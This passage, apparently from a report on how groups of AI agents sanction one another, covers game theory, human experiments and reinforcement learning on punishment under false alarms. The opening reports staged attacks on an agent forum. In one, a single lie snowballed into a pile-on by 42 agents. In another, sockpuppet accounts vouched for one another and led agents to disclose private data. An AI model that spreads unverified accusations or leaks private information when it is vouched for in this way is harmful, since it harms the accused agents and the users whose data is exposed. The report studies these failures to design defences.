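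In this case, repeating the accusation produced new false evidence. SWIM's gossip only copies a message, and Lifeguard shortens the wait when other machines report suspicions of their own. On the forum, a reader couldn't easily tell whether an agent had seen something itself or had only read the thread. The agents' agreement was very weak evidence because their comments traced back to a single invented claim.

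The votes made the error harder to correct. Upvotes brought the claim to more readers, while downvotes penalised the one agent that tried to slow the pile-on. Since a low score restricts access to tools, a pile-on like this could act as a sanction even if nobody decided to impose one.

This was one staged attack, so it doesn't show how often such pile-ons happen or whether a sincere mistake would spread as far. A sincere mistake plausibly could, since most of the 42 agents had no way of knowing that the first post was a lie. ALIGN's agents may have coped better because only an agent that had taken part in an interaction posted about it, whereas anyone could comment on the forum, and because they lost future income if they misjudged a partner. But the models and tasks also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes.

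Asking others for confirmation doesn't help if the accuser controls the accounts that answer. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, one attacker ran three accounts that vouched for one another's false story. Many agents accepted this as verification and disclosed private information, while others refused. The same trick could support a false accusation, and under a rule like Lifeguard's, the false confirmations would also leave the accused less time to respond.

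Gossip spread caution as well. After the attacks, one agent wrote a statement about protecting privacy that became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. More cautious agents might also refuse honest requests more often, but Microsoft Research gives no figures on this.

Microsoft Research recommends limiting how fast and how far messages travel, checking that apparently separate sources are independent, and recording which agent told what to whom. The platform already imposed a 30-minute delay between posts, which didn't prevent the pile-on. Recording who told whom would address the cause more directly, because an agent could trace the claims of 42 agents back to one source before treating them as independent evidence.

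## Why can a mistaken sanction end cooperation?

The pile-on in Microsoft Research's test started with a lie, but cooperation can also break down when every member is honest and wants it to last. This can happen in repeated games, where the same players meet round after round. All of them intend to cooperate, but now and then one misreads another's cooperation as a defection and punishes it. How much cooperation survives depends mainly on what the players do next.

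### Permanent punishment

The harshest response is grim trigger: a player cooperates until it sees one defection, then defects forever. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each player in every round, and each gets 0 once it has broken down. Players also discount the future, so a payoff in the next round counts only δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is below 1. If a false alarm occurs with probability α in each round, the average value of the game, V, is

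V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − α)V

The (1 − δ) is this round's payoff, scaled so that permanent cooperation would be worth exactly 1. The rest is the value of later rounds, which the players get only if there is no false alarm. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − α))

With δ at 0.99 and α at 1%, V is about 0.50, so the players lose about half the value of cooperation even though nobody cheats. In a group of ten, where each member faces one check per round and any alarm ends cooperation for everyone, the chance of a round without an alarm is only 90.4% (0.99¹⁰), so V falls to about 0.10.

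| Discount factor (δ) | V with one check per round | V with ten checks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Patience usually supports cooperation, because patient players care more about future losses from punishment. Under grim trigger, patience also lowers the value of the game, because patient players put more weight on the rounds after the first false alarm. With one check per round, that alarm comes after 100 rounds on average.

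A group can still get stuck with this strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), when everyone plays grim trigger, no single player can do better by changing strategy, yet errors eventually reduce the whole group to 1 point per round (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997, *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*). *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) concludes that a cooperative strategy needs to recover quickly from a mistake without letting defectors exploit it too much.

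### How two tit-for-tat players start a feud

Tit-for-tat, which punishes less, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made it famous, but *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) lists the strategy's inability to correct mistakes as a weakness.

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A misreads B's cooperation as a defection. A defects in the next round, while B cooperates. In the round after that, B copies A's defection and A copies B's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another misreading may restore cooperation, or it may lead to mutual defection, which gives each of them 1 point a round.

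To find the long-run result, let x be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A player cooperates if its partner cooperated and it read the move correctly, which has probability 1 − α, or if its partner defected and it missed the defection, which has probability 1 − p. So

x = x(1 − α) + (1 − x)(1 − p), which gives x = (1 − p)/(1 − p + α)

If the two kinds of error are equally likely, x is one half, however rare the errors are. Boerlijst and colleagues give the average payoff as (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25. Rarer errors only delay the decline. With a 0.1% chance of misreading each move, two players average about 500 rounds before the first error, but over a long enough game they still cooperate only half the time. This is why Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even when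 noise is arbitrarily low.

Improving a monitor's ability to detect defections makes feuds last longer, because a feud ends only when somebody overlooks a defection. According to the formula, with α at 5%, the players cooperate 80% of the time if p is 80%, but only 17% of the time if p is 99%. If they never miss a defection, cooperation eventually stops for good.

### How much to forgive

A generous tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation, and it deliberately cooperates after a perceived defection with probability q. This multiplies both α and p in the formula by 1 − q, the probability that it retaliates against a perceived defection. The table shows the share of rounds in which two such players cooperate.

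| Forgiveness rate (q) | α = 1%, p = 99% | α = 5%, p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% | 76% |
| 33% | 98% | 92% |

Even a little forgiveness helps a lot, but too much makes cheating profitable. Suppose a patient player defects once against a generous partner and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points at once, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs it 3 points, since it gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

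2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3

Permanent defection sets a looser limit. A permanent defector averages 5q + 1(1 − q) points against a generous partner, which exceeds 3 only if q is above one half. The stricter limit of one third is therefore the highest safe rate of forgiveness with these payoffs, and Boerlijst and colleagues use that rate.

Imperfect monitoring lowers this limit. Defection raises the chance of a flag by p − α instead of by 1, so the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3(p − α)(1 − q). With p at 95% and α at 5%, q can't exceed about 26%. If p − α is below two thirds, a single defection pays even against a partner that never forgives. Poor monitoring therefore increases a group's need for forgiveness while reducing how much it can forgive before defection pays.

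Having many partners also limits generosity. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) studies players whose disputes with one partner affect how they treat others. The more often this happens, and the more neighbours each player has, the less generous cooperators can be while still doing at least as well as a lone defector. An agent that trades with hundreds of others could well face this problem.

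Another option is to wait for more evidence, as tit-for-two-tats does by retaliating only after two defections in a row. If each check has an α of 1% and errs independently, the chance of misreading two given moves in a row is 0.01%. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes this strategy as far more forgiving under noise than tit-for-tat, while still resistant to exploitation. But a partner that knows the rule can defect every second round without provoking retaliation, and average 4 points. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this weakness because a cheat can't predict which defections its partner will forgive.

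### Strategies that repair an error without chance

Players can also correct errors by keeping track of who is in the wrong. In contrite tit-for-tat, each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. It retaliates only if it is in good standing and its partner isn't. After an accidental defection, the offender cooperates while its partner retaliates once, and then both cooperate.

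Under win-stay lose-shift, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. The player therefore repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0.

The table compares two kinds of error in round 1. Each cell shows A's move and then B's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy of both players | Error in round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
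|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A defects by accident | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Tit-for-tat | A misreads B's cooperation | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A defects by accident | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A misreads B's cooperation | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | A defects by accident | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
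| Win-stay lose-shift | A misreads B's cooperation | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C |

Contrition repairs an accident because both players agree on who did wrong, but it doesn't repair a false alarm. When A misreads B, A thinks its retaliation is justified and B thinks it is an unprovoked attack, so each believes the other should be contrite. In the water-filter example, contrite tit-for-tat would handle the software fault that made B advertise a life of thirty years, but not A's mistaken belief that B's true claim of three years was false.

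Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generous tit-for-tat works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation faster among players that have. They studied only errors in carrying out a move, so the result doesn't show that contrition would help after a false alarm.

Win-stay lose-shift repairs both errors, but cheats can exploit it. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector averages 3 points per round, as much as an honest cooperator. Defecting once against it earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so a player that discounts the future at all prefers to cheat. The strategy is stable only if the temptation to defect is smaller than in this game. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent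 Pavlov, which they found to be stable and immune to both kinds of error.

It also matters whether players move in turn or at the same time. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022), when players take turns and make errors, stable cooperation between players that remember only the last round always requires some random forgiveness. Agents that exchange services one request at a time are closer to this case than to a game with simultaneous moves.

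### Punishing when everyone knows the alarm is probably false

Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that a group may have to punish even when no member believes another has cheated.

They modelled a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would earn more by secretly producing extra. The firms can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a threshold. If the price falls below it, they all compete for a set number of rounds and then cooperate again.

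Under a well-designed agreement of this kind, no firm ever cheats, so every low price is a false alarm, and the firms can work this out. They must start the price war anyway. If they excused every low price as weak demand, a firm could cheat without consequences, and cheating would soon start to cause low prices.

Suppose cooperation earns each firm 1 per round, a price war earns it 0, and a cheat gains an extra 0.5. The price falls below the threshold 10% of the time when everyone is honest and 30% of the time when one firm cheats. Cheating raises the risk of a war by 20 percentage points, so a war must reduce a firm's earnings by at least 2.5 (0.5/0.2) to deter cheating. If the firms are very patient, a war of three rounds is slightly too short and one of four rounds is enough. On average the firms then cooperate for ten rounds and fight for four, so they spend 29% of their time punishing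 one another even though no one has cheated.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let g be the gain from cheating and L the cost of a punishment to each member. Deterrence requires (p − α)L ≥ g, and honest members pay αL per round on average, so the value of cooperation is at most

1 − g/(p/α − 1)

In the example p/α is 3, and the limit is 0.75. The firms get slightly less because a war has to last a whole number of rounds. If p/α were 19, the limit would be 0.97. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so when an alarm punishes everyone, better evidence raises the limit but more patience doesn't. In a large group, one cheat also tends to affect a shared signal less, which brings p/α closer to 1 and lowers the limit.

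### When patience can restore full cooperation

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, proved a loss of this kind for a simple partnership. In every round, two partners each choose how much effort, a, to put into a project. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Each partner gains 1 point if the project succeeds and loses k × a² points for their own effort. Each can see whether the project succeeded, but not how much effort the other put in.

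When k = 2.8, the best joint plan is for each partner to choose an effort of 0.357, which gives each an average of 0.357 points. In a single round, each partner would choose only half that effort and get 0.268, because it bears the full burden of its effort but shares the benefit with its partner. Repetition helps a little, but if the partners discount the future at all, their average payoff can't exceed 0.30 in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by deviating).

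If the partners are patient enough, they can reach 0.30 with a version of grim trigger in which both drop to the low effort forever after a failure. Each chooses an effort of 0.5, which is more than the efficient amount but ensures that the project fails only if somebody shirks, so there are no false alarms. With the efficient efforts, the project would fail 29% of the time even if neither partner shirked. The partners are therefore better off wasting some effort than accepting those false alarms.

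The partners can't do better because they can't tell from a failure who shirked. Punishing both destroys value. Compensating B whenever the project fails would preserve the total value but give B a reason to shirk. Radner and colleagues contrast this with relationships in which only one side's conduct is hard to observe. In those, the other side can pay the rewards and collect the penalties without weakening its own incentives.

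The result changes if the partners don't discount at all. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, shows that players who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient cooperation. They can base punishments on very long records, in which chance failures average out, and a punishment of any finite length doesn't lower their long-run average. But with even slight discounting, the 0.30 limit applies.

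Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) found in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to efficient cooperation if, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. So the evidence must distinguish between suspects statistically, even if any single outcome could be due to chance.

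This works because the group can transfer value instead of destroying it. Suppose two equally capable agents share a client's jobs, and the client publishes a separate rating for each. When one agent gets a bad rating, the other gets the next few jobs. A false alarm costs the accused agent some income, but the client's work still gets done, and over a long period two honest agents lose about equally from mistakes. If the client published only one rating for their joint work, the agents would be in the same situation as the partners in Radner and colleagues' partnership.

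Exclusion often transfers less value than this. No other member can replace the hospital with rare patients, so a group that drops it loses that value even if it suspects only that hospital.

### When each member sees something different

The firms in a cartel all see the same price, so they know when a price war has started and when it will end. Mutual policing often lacks such a public signal. Each agent may know how it has interpreted a partner's conduct but not how the partner has interpreted its conduct.

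Suppose A and B both play grim trigger, and A's private signal indicates that B defected. A knows that B intended to cooperate, so the signal is almost certainly false. B has probably seen nothing wrong and will keep cooperating unless A attacks, so A does better to ignore the signal. But if A always ignores such signals, B no longer faces a threat of punishment and can cheat safely. A cartel member can't ignore a low price in the same way, because it expects all the others to start competing whatever it does.

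One solution is to make players indifferent between their options. Boerlijst and colleagues prove that some simple strategies, which they call equalizers, give every opponent the same long-run average payoff whatever it does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one equalizer always cooperates after its partner has cooperated. After its partner has defected, it cooperates with probability 1/3 if it cooperated in that round itself, and with probability 2/3 if it also defected. Any partner then averages exactly 3. If both players use this strategy, neither gains by guessing what the other saw. But neither has a positive reason to keep using it, so this kind of cooperation is fragile. The proof assumes that players read moves correctly, though theorists have since used the same idea to build equilibria for private signals.

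Members can also tell one another what they saw, which makes their private signals closer to public ones. This requires them to report truthfully, and sharing accusations has the dangers already seen in gossip among agents.

Engineers met this problem in wireless networks where devices forward one another's data. Forwarding uses battery power, so each device has an incentive to refuse. Device A passes a packet to its neighbour B and listens for B to send it on. If another transmission collides with B's, A can't make out B's signal and may record a refusal, while B gets no sign of the error. A rarely misses a real refusal, because a collision can't easily be mistaken for B's transmission. Under the earlier formula, two tit-for-tat neighbours with a p close to 100% would end up forwarding almost nothing.

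Jaramillo and Srikant (2007) designed DARWIN, a scheme for such networks that adapts contrite tit-for-tat. Neighbours exchange their estimates of how often each has dropped packets, so B can learn that A has recorded a refusal and accept A's retaliation instead of retaliating in turn. Contrition then works after a false alarm because both devices use the same record, even if it is wrong. Jaramillo and Srikant prove that the scheme can achieve full cooperation in a simple network model.

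In *Analysis of Cooperation Strategies in Mobile Ad hoc Networks with Imperfect Monitoring*, Michiardi and Molva likewise compared their reputation system, CORE, with strategies such as tit-for-tat. The two were equivalent with perfect monitoring, but CORE did better when communication errors were possible. Rodriguez-Mayol and Gozalvez warn, however, that game-theoretic studies usually assume unrealistic conditions and underestimate how much an unreliable channel reduces detection accuracy.

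### Exclusion as attrition

A group that excludes only the accused member shrinks with each false alarm instead of collapsing after the first. If each honest member has a 1% chance per round of being permanently excluded, half remain after 69 rounds, 37% after 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰), and fewer than 1% after 500. Ye and Steinhardt's simulated platform removes agents in this way.

Readmission stops the decline. Suppose an excluded member has a probability r of returning in each round, so that the average exclusion lasts 1/r rounds. The share of honest members present, x, settles where departures equal returns:

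αx = r(1 − x), which gives x = r/(r + α)

The same formula applies to a member that cheats in every round, with p in place of α. The table also includes an honest member whose unusual data give it a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| Readmission rate (r) | Typical honest member (α = 1%) | Unusual honest member (α = 20%) | Cheat (p = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | present 9% of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
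| 1% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 33% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 71% | 34% |

With an average exclusion of ten rounds, typical honest members are present 91% of the time and cheats only 10%. The unusual honest member, the hospital with rare patients, is still absent two thirds of the time, which an average over all honest members can hide. Shorter exclusions bring that hospital back sooner but let cheats do more damage.

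These figures assume that everyone waits to return. On an open network, a cheat may come back at once under a new identity, so a low r keeps out mainly the honest members.

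## Does punishment still help people when records are wrong?

The models of repeated games assume that players follow fixed strategies or calculate perfectly. Real players have to decide whether to punish on doubtful evidence and how to respond when someone punishes them unfairly. Most direct evidence on these choices comes from experiments with people, in which the researchers set the false-alarm rate and know what every player did. That is rare in studies of AI agents. Ye and Steinhardt, for example, had to rely on a language model to judge which of their agents had broken the rules.

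The results may not carry over to AI systems. Most participants were students who played anonymously, for small sums, in groups of three to five. They usually knew how often the records would be wrong, whereas monitors on an open network often won't. Anger and other feelings may explain some of their behavior. The experiments are a better guide to simple accounting, such as how much punishment falls on cooperators and how much money the group loses to it, than to how an accused AI agent would react.

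### Three levels of punishment

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had 339 people play a public goods game in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 points and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each contribution gave all three members 10 points. If everyone contributed, each earned 30 points, and if nobody did, each earned 20. A player who kept the points while the other two contributed earned 40.

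In half the groups, the records were always correct. In the other half, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the whole group as no contribution (α = 10%), but a failure to contribute was always recorded correctly.

Some groups couldn't punish at all. Under regular punishment, a player could spend up to 5 points punishing each other player, and each point took 3 from the target, up to what the target had earned that round. Under strong punishment, each point took 6, with no such limit. The table shows averages per player per round, with net profits after all the costs of punishment.

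| Punishment | Contribution, correct records | Net profit, correct records | Contribution, noisy records | Net profit, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With noisy records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but players ended up with less than the 20 points they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The extra contributions earned each player about 2.8 points, while punishment took away about 5.7, counting what punishers spent and what their targets lost. With correct records, the extra contributions earned each player 3.4 points and the same punishment took away 2.5.

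The evidence that regular punishment made players worse off is weaker than these averages suggest. When Ambrus and Greiner compared group averages, with 18 to 20 groups in each condition, the difference between regular punishment and no punishment under noise was not significant (p = 0.319), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time. But in a regression on individual decisions that also controlled for trends over time, the loss was significant at the 5% level.

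Noise significantly lowered net profits under regular punishment (p = 0.024), and with noisy records strong punishment did better than regular punishment (p = 0.033). But in the regression, strong punishment did not differ significantly from no punishment under noise (p = 0.133). With correct records, strong punishment did significantly better than none (p = 0.035), but regular punishment did not (p = 0.737). Tests on only the last 20 or 30 rounds gave similar results, so slow learning alone doesn't explain why regular punishment failed under noise.

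Successful punishment also makes the remaining accusations less reliable, because it reduces how often players actually fail to contribute. With noisy records, players contributed 80% of the time under strong punishment and 48% under regular punishment. By Bayes' rule, about 29% of the "no contribution" records were false under strong punishment, compared with 8% under regular punishment.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

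People could avoid much of this loss by punishing less when they are unsure. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, expected people to do this but found the opposite. Their groups played ten rounds of the four-player public goods game described earlier. Each player also got 10 extra tokens a round that they could spend on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from the target.

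Players could contribute any whole number of tokens. Each of the other three players then received a separate signal of that contribution, which was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. A wrong signal was a random number from 0 to 20. At 50% accuracy, if a player contributed everything, there was a 25% chance that any one observer's signal showed less than half, and a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) that at least one of the three signals did. At 90% accuracy, these chances were 5% and 14%.

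The table gives the results for 12 groups in each condition. The last two columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players kept after paying for punishment. The data for correct signals without punishment come from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Signals | Punishment possible? | How often players punished | Average contribution | Gain kept, rounds 1–5 | Gain kept, rounds 6–10 |
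|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% correct | Yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% correct | Yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% correct | Yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% correct | No | – | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50% correct | No | – | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

When signals were only 50% accurate, players punished about twice as often as when signals were correct (p = 0.024), though slightly less harshly each time. They treated a low signal as weaker evidence, but they saw many more low signals from people who had contributed well. They earned an average of 31.2 tokens a round, compared with 35.3 in groups with equally poor signals and no way to punish (p = 0.007). Punishment was optional, so the groups that had it could have earned more by not using it.

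When signals were 90% accurate, contributions hardly fell, but the benefit of punishment no longer grew over time. In the second half, the groups kept 44% of the possible gain, which was not significantly more than groups without punishment (p = 0.162). The difference from groups with correct signals, who kept 69%, was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). Ten rounds is a short test, because punishment often reduces net earnings at first.

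Better information may be worth paying for. In *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) studied people's demand for monitoring in a noisy game of this kind. The large majority of those who monitored others punished non-cooperation, which made the groups substantially more efficient.

### How cooperators react to unfair punishment

Unfair punishment destroys points and also discourages contributors. In Ambrus and Greiner's groups of three, punished free riders became more likely to contribute in the next round, but punished contributors became less likely to, especially when they lost more points. This happened even with correct records, because some players punish contributors out of spite or over old grievances. Noisy records increase the number of contributors who are punished.

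A wrong record by itself did not significantly change what a contributor did next. Punishment discouraged contributors less when their records were wrong than when they were correct, with the wrong record offsetting an estimated two thirds or so of the effect in the regression. A player who could see the false record could presumably also see that the punisher had acted on it in good faith.

Players in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment couldn't see this, because they never learned what signals the others had received. For each punishment point they received, below-average contributors gave about 0.7 tokens more the next time, while average and above-average contributors gave about 0.5 tokens less. These reactions didn't differ significantly with the noise level, even though everyone knew that signals could be wrong. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that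 showing the accused the evidence could limit the damage. The wireless devices in Jaramillo and Srikant's scheme exchange their records for a similar reason.

Whether an AI agent would react the same way depends partly on why people react as they do. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Hopfensitz and Reuben in which punishment increased cooperation only when it evoked shame or guilt rather than anger. A program that keeps contributing whatever happens to it would avoid the loss of cooperation, though the punishment would still do direct harm.

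### Requiring a majority

In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) largely repeated their earlier experiment, with the same 10% error rate but groups of five and only 20 rounds. Each of the 480 participants had 50 points a round to keep or contribute. A contribution gave every group member 15 points, so each player earned 75 if all five contributed.

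The study compared three ways of punishing. In some groups, each player could individually spend 5 points to take 15 from another. In others, at least three of the four other members had to vote for the punishment, which then took 60 points from the target and cost each of the four 5 points. In a third set of groups, a randomly chosen member decided for all four, with the same costs.

| Who decides | Net profit, correct records | Net profit, noisy records | p-value for the effect of noise |
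|---|---|---|---|
| Each individual | 53.72 | 50.92 | 0.385 |
| Majority vote | 65.18 | 57.97 | 0.005 |
| One random member | 49.61 | 45.93 | 0.634 |

Noise reduced profits in all three cases, but the effect was significant only with voting, so this experiment did not confirm the earlier finding that noise significantly lowers profits when individuals punish. It was also a weaker test because it had fewer rounds. Every group could punish, so the experiment can't show whether noisy punishment is worse than no punishment.

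Majority voting still did better than individual punishment when records were noisy (p = 0.003), mainly because it blocked spiteful punishment. A player whose record showed a contribution lost an average of 0.2 points a round under voting, compared with 2.1 under individual punishment. But voting didn't give this protection to contributors whose records wrongly showed no contribution, because all the voters saw the same false record.

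Contributors punished by individual members gave less in the next round, while punishment by majority vote or by the randomly chosen member had no significant effect on their contributions.

### Peers or a central authority

A group can also hand punishment to an authority. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups vote for either peer punishment or automatic central fines. Their main experiment, at a university in Hangzhou, had 47 groups of five. Each player could keep 20 points or contribute them, which gave every member 8 points, so a player gained 12 points by free riding.

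Under peer punishment, each point a member spent took 4 points from the target. Under central punishment, a computer fined anyone recorded as a free rider 16 points, and every member paid 3 points a round to maintain the system. The groups played four rounds without sanctions, four with peer punishment and four with central fines. They then played four more phases of four rounds each, voting before each phase.

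With noise, each record had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, so α was 10% and the detection rate was 90%. The table shows the vote outcomes and the average earnings across all rounds that groups played under each system.

| Where records could be wrong | Groups choosing central fines | Earnings with peer punishment | Earnings with central fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 50% | 33.9 | 34.8 |
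| Peer punishment only | Over 90% | 25.3 | 35.7 |
| Central fines only | About 30% | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Both | About 70% | 27.9 | 30.5 |

Groups favoured the system with better information, and errors seem to have reduced support for peer punishment more than for the other system. But compared with groups whose records were always correct, only the rise to over 90% was significant (p = 0.01). The shift to 70% when both systems had errors could well be chance (p = 0.33), although a parallel experiment in which players could contribute any amount gave similar results.

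Errors weakened deterrence among peers. Peers punished 78% of free riders and 12% of contributors when records were correct, but 72% and 22% when records were noisy. With correct records, the average free rider lost 11.2 points more than the average contributor, nearly enough to cancel the 12 points gained by free riding. With noisy records, the difference fell to 6.8 points. The central fine was large enough to deter free riding even with errors, because free riding raised the expected fine by 16 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 12.8 points. An error rate above 12.5% would have made the fine too small to deter free riding.

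Players also earned less under peer punishment with errors than in the four opening rounds without sanctions (p = 0.01), while under central fines with errors they earned about as much as in those rounds. This comparison probably overstates how well players do without sanctions, since contributions were falling quickly throughout the opening rounds.

Markussen and colleagues found that doubt made contributors punish apparent free riders less, at least in the early rounds. Grechenig and colleagues' players similarly reacted less strongly to a low signal when signals were unreliable. Earnings explained only about half of the effect of noise on the votes. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people dislike punishing someone who may be innocent, and resent a wrongful punishment more when it comes from a peer than from an impersonal system. They didn't measure these feelings directly, and AI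 agents may have no equivalent. If so, the case for central fines between AI agents would rest on accuracy and cost, which the experimenters fixed here.

In standard theory, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as missing the guilty, because both errors narrow the gap between the guilty's chance of punishment (p) and the innocent's (α). Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that punishing the innocent can weaken deterrence more if people are averse to risk or losses, or care about fair procedure. But *Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016) reports an experiment with centrally imposed sanctions in which both errors undermined cooperation equally. When participants could choose which error to prevent, they preferred missing the guilty to punishing the innocent.

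Some groups may not need individual records. *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports experiments in which players saw noisy signals of one another's contributions but knew the group's total output exactly. Cooperation was higher when players could commit to punishing everyone if output missed a target. This resembles the cartel's price war, but knowing the exact total removes the false alarms that make price wars so expensive.

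### Fines and ostracism

People seem to use exclusion more selectively than fines when they can see what someone meant to do. In *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2014), students played with four automated partners. Each player chose how many of 10 points to contribute, and the computer then randomly changed the amount, adding or subtracting 2 to 4 points in the first two experiments. Everyone saw both the intended and the actual contribution.

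Punishing an accidentally low contribution is not a false alarm, because the shortfall is real, like the error in agent B's claim of a thirty-year filter life.

In the first experiment, with 160 students, the decision to fine depended more on the actual contribution than on the intended one. The second, with 351 students, also let them exclude a partner and get a new one in the next round. Fines still depended more on the actual contribution, but exclusion depended more on the intended one. Students were thus more willing to fine a well-meaning partner for an accident than to lose that partner. However, the penalties differed in more than severity, since punishers gave up a quarter of a point for each point they took in fines and nothing when they excluded a partner.

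The third experiment, with 258 students, tested how easily these habits change. Some students played with partners who punished according to actual contributions, and others with partners who punished according to intentions. Students moved towards their partners' rule when deciding whom to exclude, but not when deciding whom to fine. They also kept fining low outcomes when the computer had replaced a contribution with a random number, which the contributor could not have prevented.

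Students also considered whether a fine was likely to work. Some automated partners raised their contributions after a fine, while others kept them low regardless. In one case that Liddell and Kruschke selected as an illustration, with an intended contribution of 1 and an actual contribution of 2, students were about 25 percentage points less likely to exclude a responsive partner than an unresponsive one, and about 17 points more likely to fine a responsive partner if they didn't exclude it. Across all the combinations of contributions and earnings that occurred, however, the analysis showed a clear difference in exclusion for only 26% and in fining for only 15%, though never in the opposite direction.

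Judging AI systems by how they respond to a fine could harm an honest system with a false record. If it already contributes fully, it cannot contribute more after a fine, so a monitor that excludes systems that don't respond would treat it like a stubborn cheat. The students could avoid some of these mistakes because the screen showed them everyone's intentions, but a monitor usually has to infer a system's intentions from the same evidence that produced the false alarm.

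## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn about punishing?

People in these experiments knew from the instructions what a fine was, but a reinforcement-learning agent has only its reward to learn from. When several such agents learn in the same environment, researchers usually add punishment as an action that lets an agent give up some of its own reward to reduce another's. Each agent has to discover by trial and error when punishing is worthwhile and how to change its behavior after being punished.

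In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table of estimates of the future reward each action will bring in each situation. After acting, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network. Actor-critic methods train one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

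### Why punishment is hard to learn

An agent that punishes a free rider loses reward immediately. The benefit comes only if the free rider changes its behaviour, which may take many penalties, and the whole group then shares it. The agent's estimate of the value of punishing therefore tends to fall before any benefit can raise it.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) had five deep Q-network agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Some populations allowed direct punishment, where an agent punishes its own partner, while others allowed punishment by third parties or both kinds. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each version with random partners and with partners the agents chose by reputation.

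When agents lost a net 3 points by punishing a defector, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even when agents had reputations and could choose their partners. When the environment rewarded punishment enough that the punisher gained a net 2 points, all six versions learned to cooperate. The environment could reward the right punishments because it always had accurate information about who had defected, which a real network wouldn't.

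The target also has difficulty learning from a penalty, because it may have done many things shortly beforehand. If it took another agent's share, moved and then lost points, the learning rule may lower its estimate of the value of moving as well as of taking.

False penalties further weaken the connection because, as in the repeated games, they narrow the gap between p and α. If defecting gains an agent 2 points, a penalty takes away 3, and p is 95%, then cooperating is better by an average of 0.7 points when α is 5%, but by only 0.25 points when α is 20%.

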